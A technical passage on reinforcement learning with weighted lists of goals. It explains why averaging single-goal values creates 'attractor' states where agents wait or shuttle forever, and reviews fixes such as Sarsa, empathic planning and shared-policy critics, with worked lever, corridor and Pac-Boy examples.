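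Crossing routes have a similar effect. Suppose a robot can take a north or a south passage, equally long, to a junction between an east room and a west room. Its policy for the east room happens to use the north passage, and its policy for the west room uses the south passage. With equal weights, the posterior at the junction is one half for each room. A robot that commits to one goal makes two kinds of trip, while a robot following the posterior-weighted policy makes four, including one through the north passage to the west room. Each place has the same occupancy in both cases.

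The difference doesn't matter to a user who credits time in every listed goal, because that score depends only on occupancy. It matters a lot to the dispatcher who has loaded a parcel for the east room, because the committed robot delivers it every time and the posterior-weighted policy delivers it only half the time. An agent scored on the drawn goal therefore has to remember which goal was drawn.

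The conversion also works in the other direction. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) proves that, in runs of fixed length, an agent that draws one deterministic policy at the start can match any policy that randomizes at each step. The agent draws an action for every state and step in advance and records the results in a table. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that such mixtures of deterministic policies are very easy to run because they need only one random choice.

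The committed agent does better in the corridor than the random walker because it draws from a much smaller set of policies, all of which go straight to a goal. The timing of the coin flips doesn't explain the difference, since a random walker could also make all its flips at the start by drawing a table such as "right, left, left, right" and then following it.

### Imitating past successes

Posterior weighting also arises as a side effect of a popular training method. Outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning relabels runs in hindsight and trains a network to predict each action from the state and an outcome that the run later achieved. The user then gives the trained network the desired outcome as its goal. The method is simple and needs no learned values, but it pools runs in which the agent was pursuing different goals.

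In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022), the analysis splits the method into two steps. Pooling first replaces the goal-directed policies with their posterior-weighted average $\bar\pi$. Training then reweights the average policy's actions by how often they lead to the desired outcome:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g) \propto \bar\pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\bar\pi}(s,a,g).$$

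The second step always improves on $\bar\pi$. But $\bar\pi$ may be much worse at reaching $g$ than the policy that was originally pursuing $g$, and the second step may not make up the difference.

An example with two switches shows this. Switch 1 produces outcome A 70% of the time and B otherwise, and switch 2 does the reverse. An agent that already acts perfectly uses switch 1 for A and switch 2 for B, so it succeeds 70% of the time. If we pool equal numbers of its runs with each switch, 70% of the runs that ended in A used switch 1, and 30% used switch 2 and reached A by chance. A network that imitates these runs when asked for A uses switch 1 with probability 0.7 and succeeds only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of the time. Further rounds don't help, because the pooled data again contain equal numbers of runs with each switch.

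The counterexample in the 2022 paper has the same structure, with one state, two equally likely tasks and a continuous range of actions. One round made the policies about 13% worse. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that, on some problems, performance on a task falls with every round. More data or a larger network wouldn't fix this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit.

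A single state is the worst case, because the agent's goal can't be inferred from its position. If different goals take the agent through different states, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on one goal, so there is little to average. If the goals require the same actions, averaging can help by reducing noise. Averaging does harm in shared states where the goals require different actions. In the corridor without slips, the only shared state is the start, and every run that ended on the right began with a step to the right, so imitation recovers the correct policy for each end.

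The proposed fix, normalized cloning, trains a second network to imitate the pooled actions without seeing any outcome. Dividing the first network's action probabilities by the second's gives a quantity proportional to $Q^{\bar\pi}$. The method uses this quantity to reweight the old policy for $g$ instead of the average policy. An agent that starts by choosing switches at random would use the right one 70% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 93% after three. The proof of convergence also requires discarding runs that the policy for the relabelled goal would have been much more or less likely to produce than the policy that actually produced them, but the main experiments did not include this step.

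In a navigation task where the agent received one of two goals nine times as often as the other, ordinary cloning learned a near-optimal route only to the frequent goal, while normalized cloning learned near-optimal routes to both. Here the training weights affect the policy for each goal because they enter the posterior.

On five standard benchmark tasks, normalization improved the median result by only 3%, but the gain rose to 149% when the experimenters skewed the distribution of actions and to 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals. The benchmarks probably made the unnormalized method look better than it was because their data was close to uniform.

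### What later work has found

Later results suggest that imitating successes is sound when there is only one kind of success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that for a single success criterion and a fixed source of data, exact imitation of the successful runs never lowers the success rate. Improvement can be very slow, however. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agent starts by using them equally, one round closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) shows that repeated rounds still converge to the best policy available among the actions the agent tried at the start. These results fit the earlier diagnosis, because an agent that collects data for only one goal has nothing to average.

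The problem also depends on randomness in the environment. If each switch always produced its own outcome, no run that ended in A would have used the wrong switch. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated cloning converges to optimal behaviour in deterministic environments and, under certain conditions, comes close to it in nearly deterministic ones. The agent in these proofs receives a deadline along with its goal, so a run that reached the goal by a long detour doesn't count as a success for a short deadline. In more random environments, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can change performance abruptly.

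Ghugare and colleagues found a gap in the 2022 analysis, which treats the pooled runs as if $\bar\pi$ had produced them. This is correct for occupancy but not for what happens after a given state. In the building with two passages, $\bar\pi$ sometimes goes from the north passage to the west room, but no recorded run does. The training data therefore lacks that combination of state and goal, however many runs there are. Handling that combination requires "stitching", or joining the first part of one run to the last part of another.

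They built maze datasets that test for this, and two well-known cloning methods did poorly on them. Ten times more data barely helped one of the methods, and extra layers didn't help. Replacing some training goals with goals from other runs that passed nearby did help, improving the simpler method on five of six tasks. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead gives the network the probability of reaching the goal as an extra input.

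The usual alternative is temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of each state from the estimated value of the next and so can stitch together runs that share a state. Its advantage now looks less clear. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) finds that methods that learn from complete runs can stitch too, and that using a larger model helps more than the choice of approach. In its box-moving tasks, temporal-difference methods also failed once there were enough boxes.

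Recent benchmark scores are also mixed. In *MSPR* (2026), goal-conditioned cloning scores 45 on a medium-sized maze that requires stitching. That is about the same as several methods that learn values, but far below the 93 scored by a method that breaks the route into subgoals. On a larger maze observed through images, cloning scores 24, higher than every other method except the subgoal method.

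## Why averaging single-goal values goes wrong

A trained goal-conditioned agent can estimate, for each goal separately, how much occupancy each action could lead to. Given a weighted list of goals, it can average these estimates using the weights and take the action with the highest average. This averaged-value policy needs no further training and accepts any weights, but it can score zero on problems where drawing a goal and pursuing it works well.

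### A sum of maxima instead of a maximum of a sum

Let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the single-goal action value, meaning the occupancy of $g$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the best policy for $g$. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the values available one step later:

$$Q_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[s=g] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_g(s',a')\Big].$$

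Now multiply by $w_g$ and add over the goals. Write $\bar Q$ for the weighted average and $w(s)$ for the weight of state $s$, which is zero if $s$ isn't on the list. Then

$$\bar Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,w(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_g w_g \max_{a'} Q_g(s',a')\Big].$$

Under the mixture reading, all the goals share one policy. Let $\pi$ be the best policy for the whole list, $Q^\pi_g$ the value of goal $g$ under that policy, and $Q_w$ their weighted sum. The Bellman equation for the mixture is

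$$Q_w(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,w(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} \sum_g w_g\, Q^\pi_g(s',a')\Big].$$

The average takes the maximum over next actions separately for each goal and then sums the results, whereas the mixture's equation sums over goals first and then takes the maximum, which selects one action for all of them. Each $Q_g$ is calculated as if the agent will pursue $g$ from the next step on, so the average adds up the values of incompatible plans as if the agent could carry out all of them.

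A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, because each goal does at least as well with its own best action as with a shared one. So $\bar Q \ge Q_w$ everywhere, and the average never underestimates what the agent can achieve on the list. (This is the inequality $I \ge M$ again, applied after the agent's first action.)

An overestimate would be harmless if it were the same for every action. To see where it is large, define the disagreement at a state as

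$$\delta(s) = \sum_g w_g \max_a Q_g(s,a) - \max_a \bar Q(s,a).$$

This is zero if some action is best for every goal on the list, and positive otherwise. Substituting it into the equation for the average gives

$$\bar Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,w(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\delta(s')\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} \bar Q(s',a')\Big].$$

That is the Bellman equation of an ordinary problem with an extra reward of $\gamma\,\delta(s')$ for entering $s'$. The averaged-value policy is therefore optimal for the wrong reward, one that includes a bonus for visiting states where the goals require different actions. The policy can collect this bonus repeatedly by putting off the choice between them.

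### Waiting at the levers, shuttling in the corridor

In the three-levers example, the averaged-value policy reaches the mixture optimum. Levers a and b each average 0.36 and lever c averages 0.45, so the agent pulls lever c. Averaging causes no error here because the pull is the agent's last real decision, which leaves no later choices on which the goals could disagree.

Suppose there is a fourth lever, "wait", which leaves the agent where it is for one step. Waiting doesn't help, so the informed value, the mixture optimum and the committed score stay at 0.72, 0.45 and 0.36. But an agent that wants A can wait and then pull lever a, for an occupancy of $0.9 \times 0.72 = 0.648$, and an agent that wants B can get the same occupancy by waiting and then pulling lever b. The average for waiting is therefore 0.648, well above the 0.45 for lever c, so an agent that averages the single-goal values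 waits. The values are the same at every later step, so it waits forever and scores 0.

At the levers, $\delta = 0.72 - 0.648 = 0.072$, so the imaginary bonus for each wait is $0.9 \times 0.072 = 0.0648$. Collecting this bonus at every step forever is worth $0.0648 / (1 - 0.9) = 0.648$, which is the entire estimated value of waiting.

The agent gets stuck even though the corridor has no "wait" action. It starts at 0, the absorbing ends are at −2 and 2, and each end has weight one half. Suppose the agent has reached −1. If it moves left, the value is 0.9 for the left end and 0 for the right end, because the agent can never leave the left end. The average is 0.45. If it moves back to 0, both ends are two further steps away, so the value for each is $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and so is the average. The agent therefore moves back to 0. There, moving left and moving right tie at 0.733, so it steps to −1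 or 1, returns to 0, and repeats this forever.

| Problem, γ = 0.9 | Informed value | Mixture optimum | Committed score | Averaged-value policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levers with "wait" | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0 |

Even the agent that redraws its goal at every step scores 0.34 in the corridor. It moves inefficiently but eventually reaches an end by chance, whereas the averaged-value agent consistently favours turning back.

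Both failures depend on the discount factor. The agent waits at the levers when $0.8\gamma^2 > 0.5\gamma$, which means $\gamma > 0.625$, and turns back in the corridor when $\gamma^3 > \gamma/2$, which means $\gamma > 0.71$. Patient agents are more prone to both failures because delaying a goal reduces its value less for them.

### Attractors

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) identified the swap of sum and maximum and studied how it affects behaviour. In its setup, several learners called advisors each handle one part of the reward. Each sends its action values to an aggregator, which adds them up and acts. The paper calls the usual training method "egocentric" planning, because each advisor computes its values as if it will be in control from the next step on. If each advisor handles one goal, the result is the averaged-value policy.

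They define an attractor as a state $s$ where

$$\max_a \sum_g w_g\, Q_g(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_g w_g \max_a Q_g(s,a).$$

The left side is the highest average among the available actions, excluding any that stay put. The right side is the average for staying put for one step and then carrying on. A state is an attractor exactly when the averaged-value policy would stay there if it could. The levers were already an attractor without the "wait" lever, because 0.45 is less than 0.648, but the agent had no way to stay there.

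A group of states can also trap the agent while it keeps moving among them. In the corridor, −1 and 1 are attractors (0.729 against 0.733) and 0 is not, but the agent never leaves these three states.

Their simplest example has one decision with three options: stay put, achieve goal 1 for reward $r_1$, or achieve goal 2 for reward $r_2$. Achieving either goal ends the run. Staying has a summed value of $\gamma r_1 + \gamma r_2$, so the agent stays forever if

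$$\gamma > \frac{r_1}{r_1+r_2} \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma > \frac{r_2}{r_1+r_2}.$$

With two goals weighted 70/30, any discount factor above 0.7 traps the agent. With weights of 95/5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it goes straight to the more heavily weighted goal. The agent is therefore less likely to get trapped when the weights are more uneven.

Laroche and colleagues compare the trapped agent to Buridan's ass, an equally hungry and thirsty donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water. As they point out, the comparison is a little misleading. The donkey could easily break its tie by choosing at random, but the agent strictly prefers staying where it is to pursuing either goal.

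Attractors can arise even when no goal is absorbing. Suppose there is fruit one step to the north, east and west of the agent and a wall to the south, and eating one fruit leaves the others in place. If the agent moves north, it eats that fruit, and the values of the other two are each calculated as if it then went straight to that fruit. The sum is $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$. If the agent walks into the wall, it stays where it is, and each of the three values counts a fruit on the following step, for a sum of $3\gamma^2$. The sum for the wall is higher whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 2.43, compared with 2.36 for moving north. The true values are 2.00 for the wall and 2.22 for moving north, since an agent that eats one fruit after another gets them at steps 2, 4 and 6 if it first walks into the wall and at steps 1, 3 and 5 if it doesn't. Both estimates are too high, but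 the one for the wall is further off because it counts all three fruits on the agent's next move, which can reach only one.

Two of the theorems in the paper give conditions that rule attractors out. The first condition is that no action is worse for any goal than losing a turn:

$$Q_g(s,a) \ge \gamma \max_{a'} Q_g(s,a') \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Adding up the single-goal values contradicts the definition of an attractor. The sum suits problems such as scheduling, where work on one job doesn't set back another, but it fails in navigation, where a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

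The other condition covers navigation when the agent can undo every move. If rewards are non-negative and transitions deterministic, a state with $|A|$ actions can't be an attractor when

$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{|A|-1}.$$

To see why, group the goals by the action that is best for them, and take the action whose group has the highest total value. This action preserves the group's value and delays the other goals by at most two steps, since the agent can come back. Staying put would delay every goal by one step. Moving is therefore at least as good as staying if the chosen group is worth at least $\gamma$ times all the other groups together. There are at most $|A|-1$ other groups, none worth more than the chosen one, so the bound on $\gamma$ guarantees this condition.

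With two actions, the bound is one, so a corridor in which the agent can undo every move has no attractors at any discount factor. Our corridor traps the agent only because its ends are absorbing. If the agent could leave the left end, it could move there from −1 and still reach the right end in five steps total. The average value of moving left would then be $(0.9 + 0.59)/2 = 0.745$, which is higher than the value of turning back. An agent that learned its value for each end with the other end passable would also do well in the absorbing corridor, because its values would wrongly assume that it could leave either end.

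None of these conditions guarantees a good policy. An attractor-free agent keeps making progress on something, but it may still pick the wrong thing.

The same failure appears in trained agents. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, point out that the summed values are generally too high and that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited training. They trained such an agent in a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars worth 10 points and a treasure worth 15 that ends the episode. The agent went to the cell directly below the treasure, then walked into the wall beside it until time ran out.

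Looking at each reward's value separately explained why. With a discount factor of 0.99, bumping into the wall delays the treasure by one step, which reduces its value by 1%, or 0.15 points. Taking the treasure ends the episode, so the agent can no longer get the gold. The gold's value for bumping into the wall is calculated as if the agent will go for the gold next, and the treasure's value is calculated as if it will go up, so bumping into the wall appears to offer both rewards.

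### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues tested the theory on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves in four directions through a maze with 76 positions. At the start of each game, each of the 75 positions not occupied by the player has a 50% chance of containing a fruit. The player gains one point for each fruit and loses ten for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. The game ends when the fruit is gone or after 300 steps. A perfect player would average 37.5 points, while random play averages about −80.

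The possible positions of the player, fruits and ghosts give the game about $10^{28}$ states, far too many for a table. The decomposed agents had one advisor per fruit position and one per ghost. Each fruit advisor used only the player's position, so its table covered 76 states. Each ghost advisor used the positions of the player and its ghost, so its table covered 5,776. Training lasted 50 epochs of 20,000 steps each, with 80 test games after each epoch.

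With $\gamma = 0.9$, the egocentric agent walked to the middle of the maze and stood still. It dodged nearby ghosts expertly, but otherwise it valued staying within reach of all the fruit at least as highly as going to any one piece. It scored barely better than a simple linear learner. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the same method was close to optimal and beat a standard deep Q-network that learned a single value function for the whole game.

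The theory roughly predicts this. With four actions, the bound on $\gamma$ is one third, and above that bound a position with fruit on all four sides is an attractor. But every move from such a position eats a fruit, so the agent can't stay there. To get stuck, it needs something like a wall to walk into, which leaves at most three directions with fruit and raises the threshold to one half. A discount factor of 0.4 is safely below that threshold.

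Lowering the discount factor is an easy fix, and it does little harm in this game because heading for the nearest fruit is nearly optimal. But it makes the agent give little weight to distant rewards. At $\gamma = 0.4$, a fruit five steps away is worth 0.01, compared with 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$. When random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1 was added to every advisor's reward at each step, the agent could no longer detect distant fruit reliably. An agent that used a better planning method with $\gamma = 0.9$ did better under the stronger noise than the egocentric agent did under the weaker noise.

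Changing the discount factor also changes the task, because the factor sets how much a delay matters. If a user specifies a weighted list of goals at $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that switches to 0.4 to avoid getting stuck is maximizing a different score.

### Why people average anyway

Averaged values are much easier to learn than exact ones. *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that has to collect $n$ fruits on a 10 by 10 grid as fast as possible. The fruits can be anywhere, so the full problem has $10^{2n+2}$ states. It is also a version of the travelling salesman problem, so there is probably no compact way to represent the exact values. A learner responsible for one fruit can ignore the others and needs only $10^4$ states. With five fruits, that means five tables of ten thousand entries instead of one with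 a trillion.

They also mention combining the learners without averaging, by following whichever learner outputs the highest single value. In the fruit task, this always sends the robot to the nearest fruit. In the corridor, the agent would reach an end in two steps, because after its first move one end is nearer than the other. At the levers, it would pull a or b, like a committed agent, and miss lever c.

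Laroche and colleagues directly measured how easy different targets are to learn. On a 5 by 5 grid with five fruits, they computed exact values and trained identical networks to reproduce them from 1,000 examples. The targets were the number of steps in the shortest route, the best discounted return, the sum of the single-fruit values, and the same single-fruit values as separate outputs. With exact values, the shortest route and the best return led to far better behaviour than the sum, but with trained networks the order reversed. The shortest route was the hardest target to learn, followed by the best return, the sum, and then the separate outputs. Computing the best return requires comparing every order in which the agent could eat the fruit, while computing the sum requires only the distance to each one. However, when $\gamma$ got close to one, the performance of the summed values collapsed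 because of attractors.

A poorly learned estimate of the optimal value can be worse than a well-learned estimate of the wrong value. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that summing separately optimal values generally doesn't give an optimal policy, and explicitly aim for a reasonable policy that a network can learn. Their method clearly outperformed a standard deep Q-network with the same architecture in a fruit-collecting task, and a more elaborate version played Ms. Pac-Man at an above-human level. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) reports a similar result.

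That paper's agent had several competing needs in a grid world and summed their values. It learned faster than a single deep Q-network, coped better with changes to the environment and needed less hand-coded exploration. A proposed explanation is that pursuing one need takes the agent to places it may not have visited while pursuing another.

These successes are consistent with the theory. Eating one fruit or meeting one need usually leaves the others available, so a wrong choice only wastes some time. A wrong choice does much more harm in the lever and corridor examples, because serving one goal there rules out the other.

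### Evaluating every goal under the same policy

Averaging goes wrong because it evaluates each goal under its own future policy. The direct fix is to evaluate all the goals under the same policy. For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so the weighted sum of the goals' values is exactly the value of the weighted list of goals. This still leaves open which policy to use.

The simplest choice is to compute each goal's values for a policy that picks actions at random. van Seijen and colleagues prove that the sum of these values is exact, and in their fruit task they worked better than the separately optimal values. Laroche and colleagues call this "agnostic" planning. It has no attractors, but choosing the best action according to a random policy's values guarantees only that the agent does better than random. The agent would avoid a bridge, because someone moving at random would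 fall off it. In Pac-Boy, it kept away from fruit near the ghosts and rarely cleared the maze.

It is better to calculate each goal's values for the policy the agent actually follows. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied an agent made of subagents, each with its own reward function, and an arbitrator that takes the action with the highest summed value. They found that the overall behaviour is suboptimal when the subagents use Q-learning, but globally optimal when they use Sarsa, a closely related algorithm.

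The two algorithms differ only in which next action they use to update a value. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and lands in $s'$, each goal's value moves towards

$$r_g + \gamma\, Q_g(s', a'),$$

where $r_g$ is the reward for that goal. There are three natural choices for $a'$:

| Next action $a'$ in the update for goal $g$ | Name | What the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| The best action for $g$ alone | Local Q-learning, egocentric planning | A different policy for each goal |
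| The action the agent actually takes next | Local Sarsa | The agent's current policy, including its exploration |
| The action with the highest weighted sum over all goals | Empathic planning | The policy the agent would follow without exploring |

Simpkins and Isbell (2019) explain in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* that Sarsa has an advantage because its values reflect the arbitrator's actual choices. No subagent controls what the agent does, so values that assume such control are biased.

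The lever example shows how this can get an agent to stop waiting. Suppose the agent starts with the single-goal values, so that waiting is worth 0.648 for each goal. Under local Q-learning, this value stays the same after every wait, because lever a is still available for A and lever b for B. Under Sarsa, the agent waits and then waits again, so each full update multiplies the value of waiting by 0.9. After four updates, the value has dropped to 0.425, and lever c is the better choice at 0.45. From then on, waiting means pulling lever c one step later, which is worth only 0.405, so the agent has no reason to go back to waiting.

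A learning agent has to try actions that look bad, and Sarsa's drawback is that its values include the reward lost by trying them. As Juozapaitis and colleagues note, people usually switch exploration off when they deploy the agent, so the values describe a policy it no longer follows. Exploring less during training isn't a full solution, because the agent needs to try an action to learn its value.

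Empathic planning removes this mismatch. Let $f(s')$ be the action with the highest weighted sum in $s'$. Each goal's value satisfies

$$Q_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[s=g] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q_g(s', f(s'))\big].$$

Multiply by the weights, add over the goals, and write $Q_\Sigma$ for the weighted sum:

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,w(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q_\Sigma(s', f(s'))\big].$$

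By definition, $f(s')$ is the action that maximizes $Q_\Sigma(s',\cdot)$, so

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,w(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_\Sigma(s',a')\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the mixture, with the maximum correctly taken outside the sum. The equation has only one solution, so $Q_\Sigma$ is the optimal value for the list, and the agent that follows it reaches the mixture optimum.

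The proof shows that a solution of these equations is optimal, but not that learning will find it. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that learning does find it when values are stored in a table. The summed value converges because it follows ordinary Q-learning. Convergence is harder to prove for the individual values, because the update for one goal depends on the values of all the others, and the usual argument that each update shrinks the error doesn't apply at first. They prove that it applies after a finite number of updates, so every goal's value converges to its value under the best overall policy. In their grid world, this method and Sarsa both learned the optimal policy. In a simulated Moon landing, both learned to land safely, while the agent with separately optimal values got steadily worse.

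The proof of optimality also assumes that every advisor receives the full state. This partly defeats the purpose of having small advisors. A Pac-Boy advisor that receives only the player's position and its own fruit can't reliably predict what the agent will do about the other fruit, so the guarantee no longer holds. In practice, the empathic agent in Pac-Boy still learned a near-optimal policy within ten epochs at $\gamma = 0.9$, although it had difficulty finishing the last few fruits. It was also the agent that withstood the stronger noise. The egocentric agent with $\gamma = 0.4$ uses a cruder method, but its short-sightedness did no harm here, and it trained slightly faster and finished its games about 20 turns sooner.

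### Recent systems with one critic per goal

Two robotics papers from 2026 use the same principle with neural networks. Both train an actor, the policy that chooses actions, alongside a critic, which estimates values. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) breaks a long task, such as loading a dishwasher, into subgoals. The policy does not take the subgoals as input. The critic estimates a separate value for each subgoal under this single policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase a weighted sum of these values. *VADAR* proves that the sum equals the value of the combined reward when the weights are fixed and the values are exact.

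Their own system doesn't quite satisfy these conditions, since its weights change as the robot completes subgoals and it caps the values. It still did well in simulation, where it was the only method to learn the dishwasher task reliably and had nearly twice the success rate of the best alternative on a pan-soaking task. Counting later subgoals was essential. A version that gave all the weight to the current subgoal did no better than ordinary goal-conditioned training, because how a robot completes one step affects whether it can do the next.

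Saxena and colleagues conclude that keeping the values separate helps the network learn, even if their sum is equivalent to a single combined reward. When they combined the rewards first and trained one critic on the total, this approach failed on the harder tasks. A robot that is far from finishing may be close to its next subgoal, so the separate values give the network useful feedback much earlier.

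In another test, the policy was frozen and the critic was used only to choose the best of four proposed actions. Success on a tea-arranging task rose from 23% to 55%, while a critic trained only on the final outcome left it at 23%. When the first critic chose among 64 proposals, success fell to 22%, because the highest of many estimates is more likely to belong to an unfamiliar action that the critic overrates. Evaluating the goals under one policy removes the error due to incompatible plans, but the maximum of noisy estimates is still biased upwards.

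*Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) keeps a goal-conditioned policy and gives the critic two goals: the final goal, which determines the policy, and an intermediate goal, whose value the critic estimates under that policy. During training, a planner supplies a series of intermediate goals, and the actor learns to maximize the sum of their values. Each goal gives a reward only on the first visit, so the critic stops counting it once the agent has reached it. The sum is still exact because all its terms describe the same policy.

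The experiments include a one-legged hopping robot that must reach a given position. A competing method trained the policy to act for a distant goal as it would for a goal halfway there. The robot learned to leap forward and then fell over, because a leap reaches the nearer position but makes it hard to continue. The subgoal-aware critic also accounted for the goals after the leap, and with it the robot learned to land properly. Across five environments, the subgoal-aware method had the highest average success rate, although rewarding progress along the plan worked slightly better for the hopper and a two-legged walker. The subgoal-aware method needs more computation as the number of intermediate goals grows.

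A critic with two goal inputs is also relevant to weighted lists, because it estimates how well the policy for goal $h$ reaches goal $g$. Computing the committed score requires cross-terms of this kind, $d^{\pi_h}(g)$, which a table of single-goal values doesn't contain.

Using separate values can reintroduce the original mistake in a less obvious place. Many actor-critic methods train two value networks and use the lower estimate to counteract overestimation. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues split the reward into components and at first took the lower estimate for each component separately. The sum of these minima is never larger than the lower of the two networks' totals, so this made the total too low, and the agent performed markedly worse than the original agent, which didn't split the reward. They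 fixed this by using all the components from whichever network had the lower total.

### The price of a shared policy

Once all the values describe one policy, they depend on the weights that produced that policy. MacGlashan and colleagues note that their component values can evaluate the current policy for any combination of weights without retraining. This shows how an agent would score if the user's priorities changed, but it doesn't provide the best policy for the new priorities.

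In the hall-and-kitchen example, the occupancies of the best policy for the 70/30 list give that policy's correct score on the 20/80 list, but they don't show that walking to the kitchen would now be better. Choosing the action with the highest reweighted value won't make the policy worse, but it is generally only one step of improvement. The agent has to learn new values for the improved policy before it can take another step.

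The agent has to relearn its values only when a change of weights changes the best policy. The robot's best policy stays the same as long as the hall has more than half the weight, so the values it learned for 70/30 are still right for 60/40. When the best policy does change, the agent can reuse its old data, because empathic planning lets it learn about one policy from experience gathered with another.

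Saxena and colleagues trained separate critics for success and safety in a task where a robot pushes an object past an obstacle. This worked better than a single critic at every safety weight they tried. They suggest that each critic is easier to train because its target doesn't depend on the safety weight. That is true of the reward each critic predicts, but the values still depend on the weight, because a more cautious policy succeeds and collides at different rates.

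Weights also mean little if the values are on different scales. Simpkins and Isbell trained a simulated rabbit to find food and avoid a wolf, with one Sarsa learner for each goal. Multiplying the wolf learner's rewards by ten, as might happen if another programmer had written it, noticeably lowered the rabbit's overall score. Evaluating both learners under the same policy doesn't fix this, because the agent is correctly maximizing a badly weighted sum. Occupancies avoid this problem because every goal's value is a share of time, between zero and one.

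An agent can learn single-goal values once and average them for any list of goals a user might give, without more training, but acting on the average may leave it waiting at the levers forever. Values under a shared policy lead to the right action, but only for the list the agent trained on.

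## When combining single-goal solutions is exact

For some problems, an agent can find the right action for any weighted list of goals by combining the single-goal solutions it already has. The right combination may be an average, a maximum or a product, depending on the problem.

### No disagreement after the next action

The averaged-value policy goes wrong because its values include a bonus for entering states where the goals require different actions. If the next action can't lead to any such state, immediately or later, the bonus is zero and the average is exact. This holds even if the goals require different next actions, because the agent averages over the goals before it picks that action.

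The three levers and the moving walkway meet this condition, but the levers no longer do once the agent can also wait.

Combining single-goal solutions can give the wrong value even where the goals agree on the next action. Suppose a passage leads to a fork with an absorbing room one step to each side, the rooms have equal weight, and $\gamma = 0.9$. One step before the fork, going forward is best for both rooms, and the averaged-value agent does so. But it values this at 0.81, twice the true 0.405, because averaging includes the reward from both rooms, though the agent can enter only one. At the fork it steps back, as it did in the corridor, so it never enters a room.

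### A goal that is about to be revealed

The weighted average of the single-goal values is also the exact expected value of the next action in a different problem. In that problem, only one goal, drawn from the list, counts, and the agent learns which one right after its next action. From then on, it follows the best policy for that goal.

This calculation is well known in research on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent can't see the whole state and keeps a belief $b$, a list of probabilities for the possible states. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, proposed scoring each action by

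$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a),$$

where $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ is the value for an agent that sees everything. If the drawn goal is the only hidden part of the state, the belief is the list of weights and this formula gives the averaged-value policy. The method's name is QMDP. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes its main idea as treating all partial observability as if it disappeared after a single step. The result is never too low, because, as *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) points out, an agent can't do better with less information.

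In the lever example, the average of 0.648 for waiting is correct if waiting reveals the goal. If waiting reveals nothing, the calculation still values waiting as if the agent will learn the goal after one more step, no matter how long the agent has already waited.

There are cases in between. Suppose each wait reveals the goal with probability $q$. An agent that waits until it knows the goal has the value

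$$v = 0.9\,\big[0.72\,q + (1-q)\,v\big],$$

which is above the 0.45 for lever c when $q$ is more than about 0.19. At $q = 0.5$, the true value is 0.59. The average is too high, but it leads to the right action.

Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, use a similar example to show how QMDP fails. An agent can guess which of two equally likely states it is in, for a reward of 1 if it is right, or wait and learn nothing. The best it can do is guess, for an expected reward of 0.5. QMDP values waiting at $\gamma$, which is at least 0.9 in the example. (A common refinement assumes that the agent finds out one step later. It lowers the estimate to $0.8\gamma$, because waiting changes the state 20% of the time, but it still favours waiting.)

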